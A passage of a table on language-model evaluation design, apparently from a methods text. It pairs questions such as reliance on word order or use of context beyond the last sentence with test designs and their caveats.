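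| Can it follow a procedure without familiar vocabulary? | Invented words in a familiar layout | Unusual tokens may cause errors of their own |
| How much does it rely on word order? | The same text in original and shuffled order | Word frequencies and spelling still help |
| Can it use more than the last sentence? | Natural passages filtered by simple models and by people | The filter changes which words are the answers |
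| Which new architecture deserves a large training run? | Several synthetic tasks, checked against recall in real text | An easy synthetic task can hide a real weakness |
| Will it work on a certain kind of document? | Unaltered documents of that kind, with a partial-input baseline | The score combines several skills |
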